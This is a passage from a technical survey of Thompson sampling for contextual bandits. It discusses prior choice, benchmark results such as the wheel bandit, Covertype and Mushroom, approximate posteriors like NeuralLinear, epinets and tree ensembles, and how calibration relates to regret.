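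A wide prior on the parameters can still be a strong assumption about rewards. In a logistic model, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on an action's log odds puts almost two thirds of the probability on click rates below 1% or above 99%. After one failure, the posterior probability of a click rate below 1% is almost two thirds, compared with 2% under a uniform prior on the click rate. One unlucky result could therefore lead the algorithm to neglect a good action for a long time. The uniform priors in the route example had a similar effect.

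When there are many actions, a wide prior also has the drawback of not ruling out the unpromising ones. In simulations with ten actions, *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* found that Thompson sampling had higher regret with a uniform prior on each click rate than with the true prior, which depended on the action's features and had two peaks.

The Feel-Good bonus reduces the dependence on the prior without removing it. With a uniform prior over N models, its bound on expected regret grows with √(log N). Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 lowers the true model's prior probability p from 0.01 to 0.0001, which raises this bound by a factor of 1.4 and √(T/p) by a factor of 10. Li and colleagues' high-probability bounds still depend on how much prior probability lies near the true reward function.

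Changing the prior can't make up for leaving the truth out of the candidate models. In the self-defeating example, the app keeps switching between messages whatever its starting probabilities, as long as they are strictly between 0 and 1. In the self-confirming example, the prior only changes the odds of settling on the better message. The app would have to add models that can fit the results of both messages, for instance by estimating a separate mean for each. In the self-defeating example, those estimates would approach 0.3 and 0.1, and the app would settle on A.

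## Benchmark experiments with approximate posteriors

Neural networks and tree ensembles can fit rewards that a linear model can't, but sampling exactly from their posteriors is too slow to repeat every round. The theorems on approximate posteriors give little indication of how much reward a given approximation loses, so most of the evidence comes from test problems where the experimenter knows the right answers.

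### Turning a classification dataset into a bandit problem

An experimenter can turn a classification dataset, such as patches of forest labeled by type of tree cover, into a bandit problem by treating each example's features as the context and the possible labels as the actions. The algorithm gets a reward of 1 for picking the right label and 0 otherwise, and is never shown the label. The experimenter knows the label and can therefore calculate the regret exactly, reshuffle the examples, and run many algorithms on the same problem. Such comparisons are impossible on a live platform, where the experimenter sees only the reward of the chosen action.

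Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, built eight problems from real data, with between 3,713 and 250,000 rounds each. In Covertype, an algorithm uses 54 features of a patch of forest to choose among seven types of cover, over 150,000 rounds. Choosing at random is wrong six times out of seven, or about 129,000 times in total, and Riquelme and colleagues report every algorithm's regret as a percentage of the regret of random choice. In Statlog, the algorithm must identify the state of a space shuttle's radiator system, and one of the seven possible states is correct in about 80% of rounds. An algorithm that settles on that state early has only 23% of the regret of random choice, but learns nothing about the other six.

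Mushroom has a different reward scheme. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5, and eating a poisonous one gives either 5 or −35 with equal probability, so −15 on average. Not eating always gives a reward of 0 and no information, like the zero action in Hamidi and Bayati's traps.

The conversion has two side effects. First, these papers measure regret against the true label, which the features may not determine. If the best possible rule is right 85% of the time, it still has a regret of 1,500 after 10,000 rounds, so even a very good algorithm's regret grows linearly. Second, when there are only two labels, a reward of 0 reveals that the other label was right, so the algorithm effectively has full feedback and doesn't need to explore.

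### The wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues noticed that some of their real datasets needed little exploration, so they also designed the *wheel bandit*, a problem in which they could adjust how much exploration was needed. Each context is a random point in a circle of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first always has an average reward of 1.2. The other four have an average reward of 1.0, except when the point falls outside an inner circle of radius δ. Then one of the four, determined by the point's quadrant, has an average reward of 50.

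The ring contains a fraction 1 − δ² of the points, or 75% for δ = 0.5 and 2% for δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99, an algorithm that chose actions at random would get the high reward in a particular quadrant about once in 1,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05 would get it through random exploration about once in 20,000 rounds. In all the remaining rounds, the first action looks best.

The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret of random choice, for versions of the algorithms that Riquelme and colleagues had not tuned. The last row is calculated from the rewards above.

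| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuralLinear | 1.1 | 4.3 | 52.6 |
| Linear Thompson sampling, exact posterior | 1.6 | 5.3 | 57.9 |
| Greedy neural network | 25.1 | 89.9 | 104.2 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.9 | 90.6 | 101.8 |
| Variational inference | 8.4 | 74.7 | 102.9 |
| Expectation propagation | 123.7 | 119.5 | 103.7 |
| Always the first action | 124.4 | 122.5 | 103.7 |

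Expectation propagation almost matches the last row at every δ, so it must have taken the first action nearly all the time, even when three quarters of the contexts offered a reward of 50.

### Exact uncertainty about an imperfect model

All the neural methods in the table use the same small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, but represent uncertainty differently. Variational inference gives every weight its own normal distribution and fits the means and variances by gradient descent. The expectation propagation method does much the same with a different measure of error. Bootstrapping is a form of ensemble sampling and uses ten networks here. The greedy network does not represent uncertainty explicitly, although randomness in training makes its predictions vary a little.

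*NeuralLinear* separates learning features from estimating uncertainty. It trains the network in the ordinary way, then fits an exact Bayesian linear regression for each action on the outputs of the last hidden layer. The regression updates after every reward, while the network updates only every 20 rounds.

Riquelme and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times on reshuffled data. The next table again gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random choice, for versions whose settings they guessed in advance. The last column gives each version's average rank among more than 50 versions across all the problems, where lower is better.

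| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Thompson sampling, exact posterior | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 | 13.9 |
| NeuralLinear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 | 22.0 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 | 22.4 |
| Greedy neural network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 | 28.7 |
| Variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 | 39.8 |
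| Expectation propagation | 54.2 | 19.3 | 44.3 | 47.8 | 71.9 | 46.6 |

Variational inference and expectation propagation had done well in supervised learning, where a model trains once on a fixed dataset until it stops improving. In a bandit problem, the dataset keeps growing, so the model has to be retrained repeatedly. Training every 20 rounds means 7,500 training periods on Covertype, so each has to be short. Riquelme and colleagues used 20 or 100 small training steps per period, and the two methods' uncertainty estimates always lagged behind the data.

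They checked this explanation with a linear model, for which the best variational approximation has an exact formula. The gradient-based version improved with more training steps but always had higher regret than the exact solution. The number of training steps affected regret far more than the choice between the best variational approximation and the exact posterior. So the approximation was good enough in this case, and the extra regret came from stopping the optimization early.

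NeuralLinear avoids this problem because it computes uncertainty from a formula, even though its features are only partly trained. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that the most robust methods computed uncertainty exactly, possibly for a wrong model, on top of features learned separately. Plain linear Thompson sampling also fits that description. It had the best average rank, although it did clearly worse on Statlog and Covertype, where the rewards aren't linear.

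The real datasets are weaker evidence that Thompson sampling's exploration helps. A greedy linear model with 1% random choices had a mean rank of 18.1, ahead of the untuned NeuralLinear. On the Financial problem, a purely greedy linear model had 2.2% of the regret of random choice, while linear Thompson sampling had 5.7%. That problem has linear rewards and only 3,713 rounds, so exploration had little time to improve later choices.

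### What a diagonal covariance does to the spread

A network with a million weights has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so many methods keep only a diagonal. The two ways to do this distort the posterior differently.

Suppose a message has 30 features, all equal to 1, and the app has sent it 100 times. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1. The message's mean reward is the sum of the 30 weights. The app has observed this sum 100 times with noise, so the sum's exact posterior standard deviation is 0.1. But the data don't show how the sum divides among the weights, so each weight still has a posterior variance of 0.97. The sum is much more certain than the individual weights because the weights are negatively correlated in the exact posterior, so if one is high, the others must be lower.

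One approximation keeps the 30 variances and drops the correlations. The sum then has a variance of 30 × 0.97 ≈ 29 and a standard deviation of 5.4. This standard deviation is almost the same as before the app sent the first message, and more data would barely reduce it.

The other approximation keeps the diagonal of the inverse covariance, as mean-field variational inference does. Each weight then has a variance of 1/101, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.54. This is still too wide for the message that the app has been sending, but it shrinks as data accumulate. The approximate posterior is too narrow for comparisons that the data give no information about. For example, the difference between two weights has an exact standard deviation of 1.41, but the approximation gives 0.14.

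On Covertype, linear Thompson sampling had 34.4% of the regret of random choice, both with the full covariance and with only the diagonal of the inverse covariance. With only the diagonal of the covariance, it had 95.5%. On Statlog, the figures in the same order were 7.6%, 7.5% and 51.3%. In a simulation with 20 actions, the diagonal of the inverse covariance gave lower regret than the exact posterior, while the diagonal of the covariance got much worse as the number of features rose from 15 to 30.

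The narrow approximation could do so well because the contexts varied from round to round, which supplied much of the exploration. On the wheel bandit, an approximation that is too wide works better. At δ = 0.99, keeping only the diagonal of the covariance gave the lowest regret of any method that Riquelme and colleagues tried, at 37.8%. The excess width does little harm because the wheel has only two features, and it helps because the algorithm needs to keep trying actions that look bad.

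### Widening the last layer

NeuralLinear treats the network's features as if they were certain, so its posterior is too narrow in contexts that are rare in the network's training data. Later researchers call this kind of method a *Bayesian last layer*. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of the missing uncertainty without enlarging the regression.

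For each input, they calculate how much the output would change if each weight in the earlier layers changed slightly. They then find the matrix A that best predicts these sensitivities from the last-layer features. Finally, they run the usual Bayesian regression, but with I + AᵀA instead of the identity matrix I as the prior covariance of the last-layer weights. The predicted variance is therefore never smaller than the standard method's.

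Because the correction only widens the prior, its effect fades as data accumulate, unlike that of an inflation factor. This suits the wheel bandit, where the contexts that matter are rare. At δ = 0.99, the corrected method had 21.8% of the regret of random choice, compared with 55.8% for the standard last-layer method. At δ = 0.5, the figures were 0.48% and 1.20%. All figures are averages over 10 runs.

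But the comparison doesn't show that the standard method did worse because it lacked uncertainty in the earlier layers. A variational method that also places uncertainty only on the last layer had 24.4% regret at δ = 0.99, within about 1.5 standard errors of the new method, and slightly lower regret than the new method at δ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took those figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so differences in training could explain gaps of this size in either direction.

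### Langevin sampling and the Feel-Good bonus

Langevin sampling takes small, noisy steps to reach an approximate posterior draw and does not need the covariance matrix. Each step requires only gradients, which any neural network library can compute.

Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, compared this sampler with two more elaborate ones on eleven benchmarks. One adds a test that rejects some steps to correct the error caused by finite step size. The other, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the weights momentum as they move. Anand and Liaw ran each sampler with and without Zhang's Feel-Good bonus, which favors models that predict high rewards.

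The linear problem has 20 weights, five actions and 10,000 rounds. Basic Langevin sampling had an average regret of 62.6 over 10 runs, and the version with the rejection test had 61.3. With a bonus of λ = 0.5, these rose to 213.0 and 220.0. The results for λ = 0.5 mostly contradict the abstract's claim that the bonus generally helps in linear and logistic problems. The bonus reduced regret in only one of the logistic comparisons between basic samplers, from 202.7 to 184.8, with standard deviations of about 40.

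A smaller bonus did better. For basic Langevin sampling on the linear problem, average regret varied with λ as follows:

| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret | 62.6 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 235.8 | 612.7 |

The value at λ = 0.1 is about two standard errors below the value without a bonus, but it is the best of many combinations, so the improvement may be partly luck. The harm from a large bonus is much clearer. In the earlier example of a model that overestimates message B, each trial of B lowered the model's log weight by 0.0225. With λ = 0.5, the bonus would add 0.15 per round, so the model would keep gaining weight even if the app sent B every time.

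Anand and Liaw argue that a bonus helps when the posterior samples are accurate and hurts when sampling noise dominates. Noise can greatly increase regret. A version of the sampler that estimated gradients from small batches of data had a regret of 73.2 with 20 weights and 19,237 with 40. But noise doesn't explain the linear results, where the most accurate sampler also did worse with λ = 0.5. A simpler explanation is that the contexts were random. The bonus protects against contexts that leave the algorithm stuck on a safe action. None occurred, so the extra exploration only reduced reward.

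The next table gives their results with neural networks on real datasets, as average regret over five runs. The runs lasted 10,000 rounds, except on Covertype, where they lasted 15,000.

| Dataset | Langevin sampling | With Feel-Good bonus | Epsilon-greedy | UCB rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 2,658 | 2,444 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 4,629 | 4,798 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,005 | 2,112 |
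| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,905 | 1,719 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 154 | 214 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 372 | 2,981 |

Epsilon-greedy had the lowest regret on three of the six datasets. The bonus made no meaningful difference on three datasets and increased regret on the other three. Anand and Liaw point out that the random order of training steps already makes a network's predictions vary, so the network explores without a bonus. Adding one can push the sampled weights into regions where the network fits the data badly.

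Averages over five runs can hide large differences between runs. The UCB rule's average of 2,981 on Shuttle has a standard deviation of 4,226, so it probably reflects one or two very bad runs. On Adult, the results are poor for every method. The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about 24% of the people in the data do. Always answering "no" would therefore make about 2,400 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, slightly fewer than any method in the table.

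### Tree ensembles

Most of these datasets are tables of unrelated measurements, for which ensembles of decision trees often predict better than neural networks. *BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty et al., 2026) combines Thompson sampling with Bayesian additive regression trees. It models each action with a sum of 100 small trees, each of which splits the contexts into a few regions and adds a constant for each region. A prior keeps the trees shallow. The algorithm approximates the posterior by proposing random changes to the trees and accepting or rejecting each one. It recomputes the posterior fewer than 75 times in 10,000 rounds and draws from a stored set of samples in between.

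BFTS had the lowest average regret on five of nine classification datasets and an average rank of 1.9 among six methods. On Adult, its regret was 1,539, compared with 1,756 for linear Thompson sampling and 2,400 for always answering "no". On Mushroom, BFTS had a regret of 54 and linear Thompson sampling had 501. BFTS was worse than linear Thompson sampling on Covertype (3,734 against 3,480) and GasDrift (818 against 481). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, BFTS had a regret of 4,385, while a neural version of Thompson sampling had 1,701.

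Much of BFTS's advantage over linear and neural methods seems to come from how well trees fit this kind of data, and not necessarily from better exploration. Four of the nine datasets have only two labels, where a wrong answer reveals the right one, so there is less need to explore. Two other tree-based methods, which use heuristic uncertainty estimates, came second and third in average rank. On Adult, the better of them had a regret of 1,557, almost the same as BFTS.

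Deng and colleagues also tested calibration directly on simulated problems, where they knew every action's true mean reward. On one nonlinear problem with 20 features, the 95% intervals of BFTS contained the true mean 94.4% of the time after 10,000 rounds, while most other methods' intervals contained it much less often. BFTS had a regret of 660 on this problem, compared with 1,445 for neural Thompson sampling and 8,222 for linear Thompson sampling.

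When the rewards were linear, BFTS's intervals still had about the right coverage but were wider than those of the linear methods. Its regret was 636, compared with 91 for a linear UCB rule. A flexible model can be calibrated and still need far more data to reach a decision than a model that makes the right assumption.

The sampler hadn't converged. After 10,000 rounds, the standard diagnostic still showed noticeable differences between the sets of trees produced from several starting points. Deng and colleagues argue that this matters little because the probability of choosing each action had stabilized, changing by only 3 to 8 percentage points between checks. Those probabilities could still be wrong, but the measured coverage makes that less likely on these problems.

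### Tuning and data that don't change

Published regret figures depend heavily on who chose the settings. Deng and colleagues reran neural Thompson sampling, choosing its settings from 20 combinations with one short pilot run each, and compared their results with the originally published ones on the same datasets. Regret was 3,980 in the rerun and 2,093 in the published results on Adult, and 789 and 115 on Mushroom. The rerun did slightly better on Magic Telescope. BFTS, run with default settings, had lower regret than both the rerun and the published results on these three datasets and on Shuttle, so its lead there doesn't depend on the poor rerun.

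Riquelme and colleagues had measured the same effect by tuning each method on one dataset and testing it on others. On Statlog, variational inference with guessed settings had 12.6% of the regret of random choice. Tuning on Statlog cut this to 1.9%, while tuning on Mushroom raised it to 25.3%, roughly the regret of always naming the most common state. An app's designers can't rerun their first 10,000 users with better settings, so the untuned figure is usually the one that matters to them.

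Baselines need the same care. Linear epsilon-greedy was among the better methods in Riquelme and colleagues' tests, but in Anand and Liaw's linear problem it had a regret of 19,879, over 300 times that of Langevin sampling. The contexts there were random and each action had its own weights, so even a purely greedy method should do well. The high regret probably reflects how they implemented the baseline rather than the rule itself. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained network to approximate Bayesian predictions in a single pass, so it has no network to train during the run.

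Shuffling the examples also removes the changes in users and their tastes that occur on most real platforms. On shuffled data, the last thousand contexts look like the first thousand, and the algorithm's actions don't affect later contexts, so the posterior should keep narrowing. If tastes drift, a posterior that keeps narrowing eventually becomes too narrow, because old observations describe behavior that has since changed.

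*Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) addresses drift by assuming that every weight takes a small random step in each round. The algorithm adds this uncertainty to its posterior, which eventually stops narrowing. It keeps a full covariance matrix for the last layer and a compressed one for the earlier layers, and it updates all the weights after every reward without storing past data. On bandit problems with changing rewards, the paper reports better performance than competing methods with less computation.

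However, the method scores each action with a simulated reward that includes noise, the version of Thompson sampling that Russo and colleagues warned against. If users' tastes change over time, some permanent exploration is useful, but the amount should depend on how fast they change, not on how noisy individual responses are.

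## Which uncertainty has to be calibrated

An agent can make perfectly calibrated predictions and still be unable to tell from them which action to test. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example. Suppose there are 100 actions, and the agent knows that 99 of them give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the two cases are equally likely. The correct probability that the next reward is 1 is 50% for every action, so these predictions don't distinguish the last action from the others.

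The last action is the only one worth testing, and one trial shows whether it always yields a reward. Exact Thompson sampling tries it with probability 1/2 in each round, because it always yields a reward in half of the draws. The expected total regret is 0.5, however many known actions there are. An agent that relies only on predictions of single rewards has to choose at random until it picks the last action, so with 100 actions its expected regret is about 25.

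Predicting two rewards together distinguishes a known action from the last action. The probability that both trials succeed is 25% for a known action but 50% for the last one. For yes-or-no rewards, the probability of two successes is the square of the mean success rate plus the posterior variance of that rate. A *joint prediction*, which covers several outcomes together, therefore contains the uncertainty that Thompson sampling needs, while a *marginal prediction*, which covers one outcome alone, does not.

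### Measuring joint predictions

Joint predictions also capture how different actions are related. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a site that recommends two films to a user of unknown type. In the first pair, each film pleases a different type of user almost every time and the other type almost never. In the second pair, each film pleases 73% of a different type and 50% of the other. The films in the second pair look better individually, with a success rate of 62% each against 50%. But a user will dislike both about 13% of the time, while the first pair almost always contains a film that the user likes.

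Wen and colleagues prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for a good decision. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that acts on approximate joint predictions loses at most √(2 × error), where the error is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact predictions. An error of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1. This bound covers a single decision, but they also prove that a variant of Thompson sampling has near-optimal regret when its joint predictions are accurate. The variant needs only simulated outcomes, so it works with any representation of uncertainty.

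Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, measured both kinds of prediction on problems generated by random neural networks. Each problem has two input features and two labels. The experimenters know the true label probabilities, so they can calculate how far each method's predictions are from them, for one outcome and for ten together. These are some of the results:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss on one outcome | Loss on ten outcomes |
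| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Variational inference | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first three columns hardly differ, while the last varies by almost half. The single network treats the ten outcomes as independent, so its loss on them is about ten times its loss on one. A method can do better because the probability of ten outcomes is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A low loss on all ten therefore requires a method that would learn quickly from the first few, as a bandit algorithm must. Langevin sampling performed best, but it needed orders of magnitude more computation than its competitors.

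### Ensembles and epinets

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights but fit the same data, and the table shows that different starting weights alone do little to improve joint predictions. *Prior functions* fix this by adding an untrained random network to each member and training the rest of the member until the sum fits the data. For messages that the app has often sent, the trained part cancels out the random part, so the members agree. For messages it has rarely sent, the random part remains, so the members disagree and some of them will recommend those messages. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) gives the same reason for using prior functions in the search for new molecules: the training loss reduces uncertainty only near the training data.

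Large ensembles take a lot of compute and memory, because 100 members mean training and storing 100 networks. An *epinet* is a small network that adds uncertainty to a single large one. It takes the large network's internal features and a short list of random numbers, and its output is added to the large network's prediction. Part of the epinet is an untrained random network, which works like a prior function. Thompson sampling draws the random numbers once per round and scores every action with them, so the scores all come from one model.

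*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tested six methods over 50,000 rounds on a bandit problem with 1,000 actions, each with 100 features. A random network determined the probability of a reward. The epinet had lower regret than the large ensembles and used far less computation. Across methods and random seeds, bandit performance had a correlation of 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81) with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21) with the quality of marginal predictions.

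The comparison is less decisive than these two numbers make it look. The methods had been tuned until their marginal predictions were almost equally good, which left little variation in marginal quality to correlate with regret. A method with much worse marginal predictions would probably also have had higher regret. The many points in the correlation also come from only six methods, and the problem had no changing contexts to supply exploration. The experiment does show that accuracy and marginal calibration can fail to identify the better method, even when the difference in regret is large.

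The size of the untrained part still has to be chosen, and it plays the same role as the width of a prior. On a set of small reinforcement learning tasks, the epinet was somewhat less robust than other methods to changes in reward scale.

### Sampling the reward instead of its mean

A second mistake, which Russo and colleagues warned against, is drawing simulated rewards instead of mean rewards. It is easy to make with models that only predict the next reward, noise included. *Position* (2026) describes the usual way of separating noise from uncertainty about the model. Total uncertainty about an outcome, measured by its entropy, is the average entropy that would remain if the model's parameters were known, plus the information that the outcome would give about those parameters. In the example with 100 actions, every action has a total entropy of 0.69, which is all noise for the known actions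 and all information for the last one. The separation assumes that the candidate models include the true one.

Suppose the app has the exact success rates, 60% for message A and 50% for message B. If it simulates one response to each message and sends whichever succeeds, breaking ties by coin toss, it sends B 45% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds it loses 450 walks, compared with 500 for choosing at random. The simulated responses come from a perfectly calibrated distribution, and more data would not change the result.

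The pretrained network in PFN-TS predicts noisy rewards, so Tan and colleagues needed a way to estimate uncertainty about the true mean. A good model's predicted mean would settle on the true mean if it saw unlimited data, so uncertainty about the true mean is uncertainty about how far the prediction still has to move. The algorithm estimates this from how much the prediction has moved so far.

The algorithm computes the predicted mean from the first 2 observations, then from the first 4, 8, 16 and so on. If m(s) and m(t) are the predictions from two successive sizes s and t, it calculates

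(m(t) − m(s))² × st/(t − s)

for each pair and averages the results. Dividing this average by the number of observations gives the posterior variance. To see why the weights are right, suppose the prediction is a simple average of rewards with noise variance 1. Going from s to 2s observations moves the average by an amount with variance 1/s − 1/(2s) = 1/(2s). The weight is 2s, so the expected result is 1, which is the noise variance. Dividing by n gives 1/n, the variance of an average of n rewards.

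For an action with 1,024 observations, this takes 10 predictions instead of 1,024. But the estimate uses only nine squared differences, so the estimated variance would typically be off by almost half even under ideal conditions. With 16 observations there are three differences, and the typical error is about 80%. The draw also uses only the data up to the last doubling, so with 2,000 observations it leaves out the most recent 976.

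Tan and colleagues also tested a version that sampled from the network's predictions of noisy rewards, which did substantially worse. Greedy selection with the same network was competitive when the better action was easy to identify, but Thompson sampling kept an advantage on harder problems. Averaged over five runs, PFN-TS had a regret of 233 on a standard nonlinear problem with 10,000 rounds, against 680 for the tree-based BFTS. When rewards were linear, its average regret over five runs was 261, against 67 for linear Thompson sampling.

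Separate tests of the uncertainty estimates matched this pattern. On the linear problem, the 95% intervals for the mean reward contained the true value too rarely. On the nonlinear one, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were shorter than those of a Bayesian tree model. But linear Thompson sampling would have an advantage on linear rewards in any case, so the regret on that problem doesn't measure the effect of the narrow intervals.

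The method did badly on Shuttle, with a regret of 681 against 108 for BFTS. Most actions in that dataset give no reward for many rounds. If every reward so far is 0, the predicted mean barely changes, and the formula gives a variance close to zero even after only a few observations. Tan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance.

Another method, *Decoupled PFNs* (2026), avoids the conversion by using a pretrained network that outputs uncertainty about the underlying signal separately from the noise. It was designed for Bayesian optimization, the search for the best input to an unknown function in as few evaluations as possible.

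### Correct spreads with missing correlations

Both pretrained methods can still get the joint distribution wrong. *Decoupled PFNs* draws each candidate's score separately, as does PFN-TS when a single model covers all actions. *On Thompson Sampling and Bilateral Uncertainty in Additive Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes the same shortcut in models that add up several components. Sampling each component separately takes less computation and can run in parallel, but it ignores the correlations between components.

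Separate draws already misled the app when it chose between two evening messages, and the error can be much larger with many similar actions. Suppose the app has a standard message and 100 nearly identical variants of another message. The variants' success rate is estimated to be 5 percentage points lower, with a posterior standard deviation of 2 points, and nearly all of this uncertainty is shared among them. With one shared draw, the app sends a variant with probability Φ(−2.5), or 0.6%. With 100 separate draws, it sends a variant 46% of the time, because at least one draw is often higher than the standard message's rate. The app therefore explores about 75 times too often, even though each variant's own distribution is exactly right.

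### Recalibrating a bandit algorithm

Few experiments have changed calibration on purpose and then measured the effect on reward. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so with LinUCB. Their recalibration step compares predicted quantiles with observed frequencies. If only 70% of rewards fall below the predicted 90% quantile, for example, it relabels that quantile as the 70% quantile. The table gives average total reward over 10 runs of 2,000 rounds:

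| Problem | LinUCB | Recalibrated LinUCB | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, linear rewards | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no difference when the linear model was correct, and it helped on the real datasets, where the model was wrong. The gain on Mushroom is uncertain because both figures have margins of about 160, compared with at most 5 on the other three datasets. Even the recalibrated algorithm earned only 17% of the possible reward on Adult, so the wrong model remained a much bigger problem than the wrong intervals.

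In the cases that Malik and colleagues examined, the original algorithm underestimated the reward of the best action and overestimated the reward of the action it took. Recalibration can shift the center of a distribution as well as change its width, so some of the gain may come from better estimates of the mean. That part of the gain should carry over to Thompson sampling.

The change in width may not carry over, because the recalibration step compares predictions with observed rewards, which include noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and the app has tried one message 10 times and another 1,000 times. The standard deviations for the mean rewards are 0.32 and 0.03, so a confidence-bound rule adds a much larger margin to the first message. If the distributions include noise, the standard deviations are 1.05 and 1.00. The difference between the margins is then six times smaller, so the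 rule explores less. Thompson sampling would explore far more, because it would draw from distributions whose standard deviations never fall below 1. A recalibrated version of Thompson sampling would have to remove the noise first, as PFN-TS does.

This distinction also helps to explain a puzzling result from Bui, Mallada and Liu (2025), in *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*. Their algorithm applies a confidence-bound rule to a network's last layer and gives less weight to noisier observations. They drew reliability diagrams, which plot the share of rewards that fall below each predicted quantile against the stated probability. A calibrated method produces a straight diagonal line, and the calibration error adds up the squared distances from it. On a simulated problem with four actions and 10,000 rounds, they found the following averages over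 five runs:

| Algorithm | Total reward | Calibration error | Average spread of predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinUCB | 7,459 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| NeuralUCB | 10,658 | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 10,929 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bui and colleagues' algorithm | 11,327 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Bui and colleagues point out that their algorithm has the best calibration and the highest reward. But Neural-LinUCB has the worst calibration and the second-highest reward, so calibration error doesn't predict the ranking. The noise variance in this problem was drawn at random between 0 and 1, which gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.7. A method whose predictions have a spread of 0.2 will fail a calibration test against noisy rewards, even if 0.2 is the right uncertainty about the mean. Weighting the observations also improves the new algorithm's estimated means, so its higher reward may have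 little to do with its intervals.

### Is calibration more important than sharpness?

Malik and colleagues argue that it is much better for a model to be calibrated than sharp, meaning that accurate coverage should come before narrow intervals. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, support this by proving that a calibrated model correctly predicts the average of any non-negative quantity that only rises or only falls as the outcome increases.

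The theorem concerns an average over all inputs, so it doesn't guarantee good choices. Suppose message A works for 60% of new users and 50% of long-standing ones, message B works for 50% and 60% respectively, and half of the users are new. A model that predicts 55% for every user and message is calibrated and gets the average reward right, but it gives no reason to prefer either message for anyone. Conversely, Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

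Deshpande and Kuleshov's best evidence is an example of overconfidence. They searched for the minimum of a function with one input, starting from three points outside the region containing it. The original model's predictions were too confident in that region, so the search never sampled there and stayed at a worse local minimum. Recalibration widened the model's intervals, and the search found the true minimum almost immediately. In some repetitions, the starting points were already close to the minimum, and the two versions performed about the same.

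This is an argument against intervals that are too narrow, and it fits Phan and colleagues' experiments with wide and narrow posteriors. The argument is weak when varied contexts provide the exploration, as in Singhvi and colleagues' problem.

### Why it is hard to check calibration while learning

Because of bandit feedback, an algorithm's own data are a poor test of its forecasts for actions it rarely takes. Suppose the app has sent message A 9,990 times and message B 10 times. If its 90% prediction intervals cover 90% of outcomes for A and none for B, overall coverage is still 89.9%. But the forecasts for B determine whether the app should explore.

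Choosing data based on earlier results also biases simple estimates. For example, an app might drop a message if the first user doesn't respond and otherwise send it to many more users. If the message works half the time, its observed success rate stays at 0 in half of all runs and ends up near 50% in the other half, so it averages about 25%. An exact posterior with the right prior corrects for this. If success rates are uniformly distributed across messages, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 1/3 after one failure, which is the true average for messages whose first trial fails. An approximate posterior isn't guaranteed to match that average.

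Even for an action that the app takes often, single rewards provide little information about whether its uncertainty about the mean reward is calibrated. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the app's posterior variance for the mean is 0.01, but the correct value is 0.04. The posterior is then half as wide as it should be. The app predicts a variance of 1.01 for the next reward when it should predict 1.04, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 9,000 independent forecasts. For the average of 100 rewards from the same action, the two variances are 0.02 and 0.05, and a handful of such averages would start to reveal the error. Joint predictions had the same advantage in the first example.

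Researchers avoid these problems by testing calibration where they know the answers. Bui and colleagues checked each action separately on held-out data at four points during learning. Tan and colleagues removed the bandit algorithm and fitted their model to randomly drawn data. But Deshpande and Kuleshov scored forecasts only at the points their algorithm chose, so their lower calibration errors are weak evidence of calibration in the regions it avoided.

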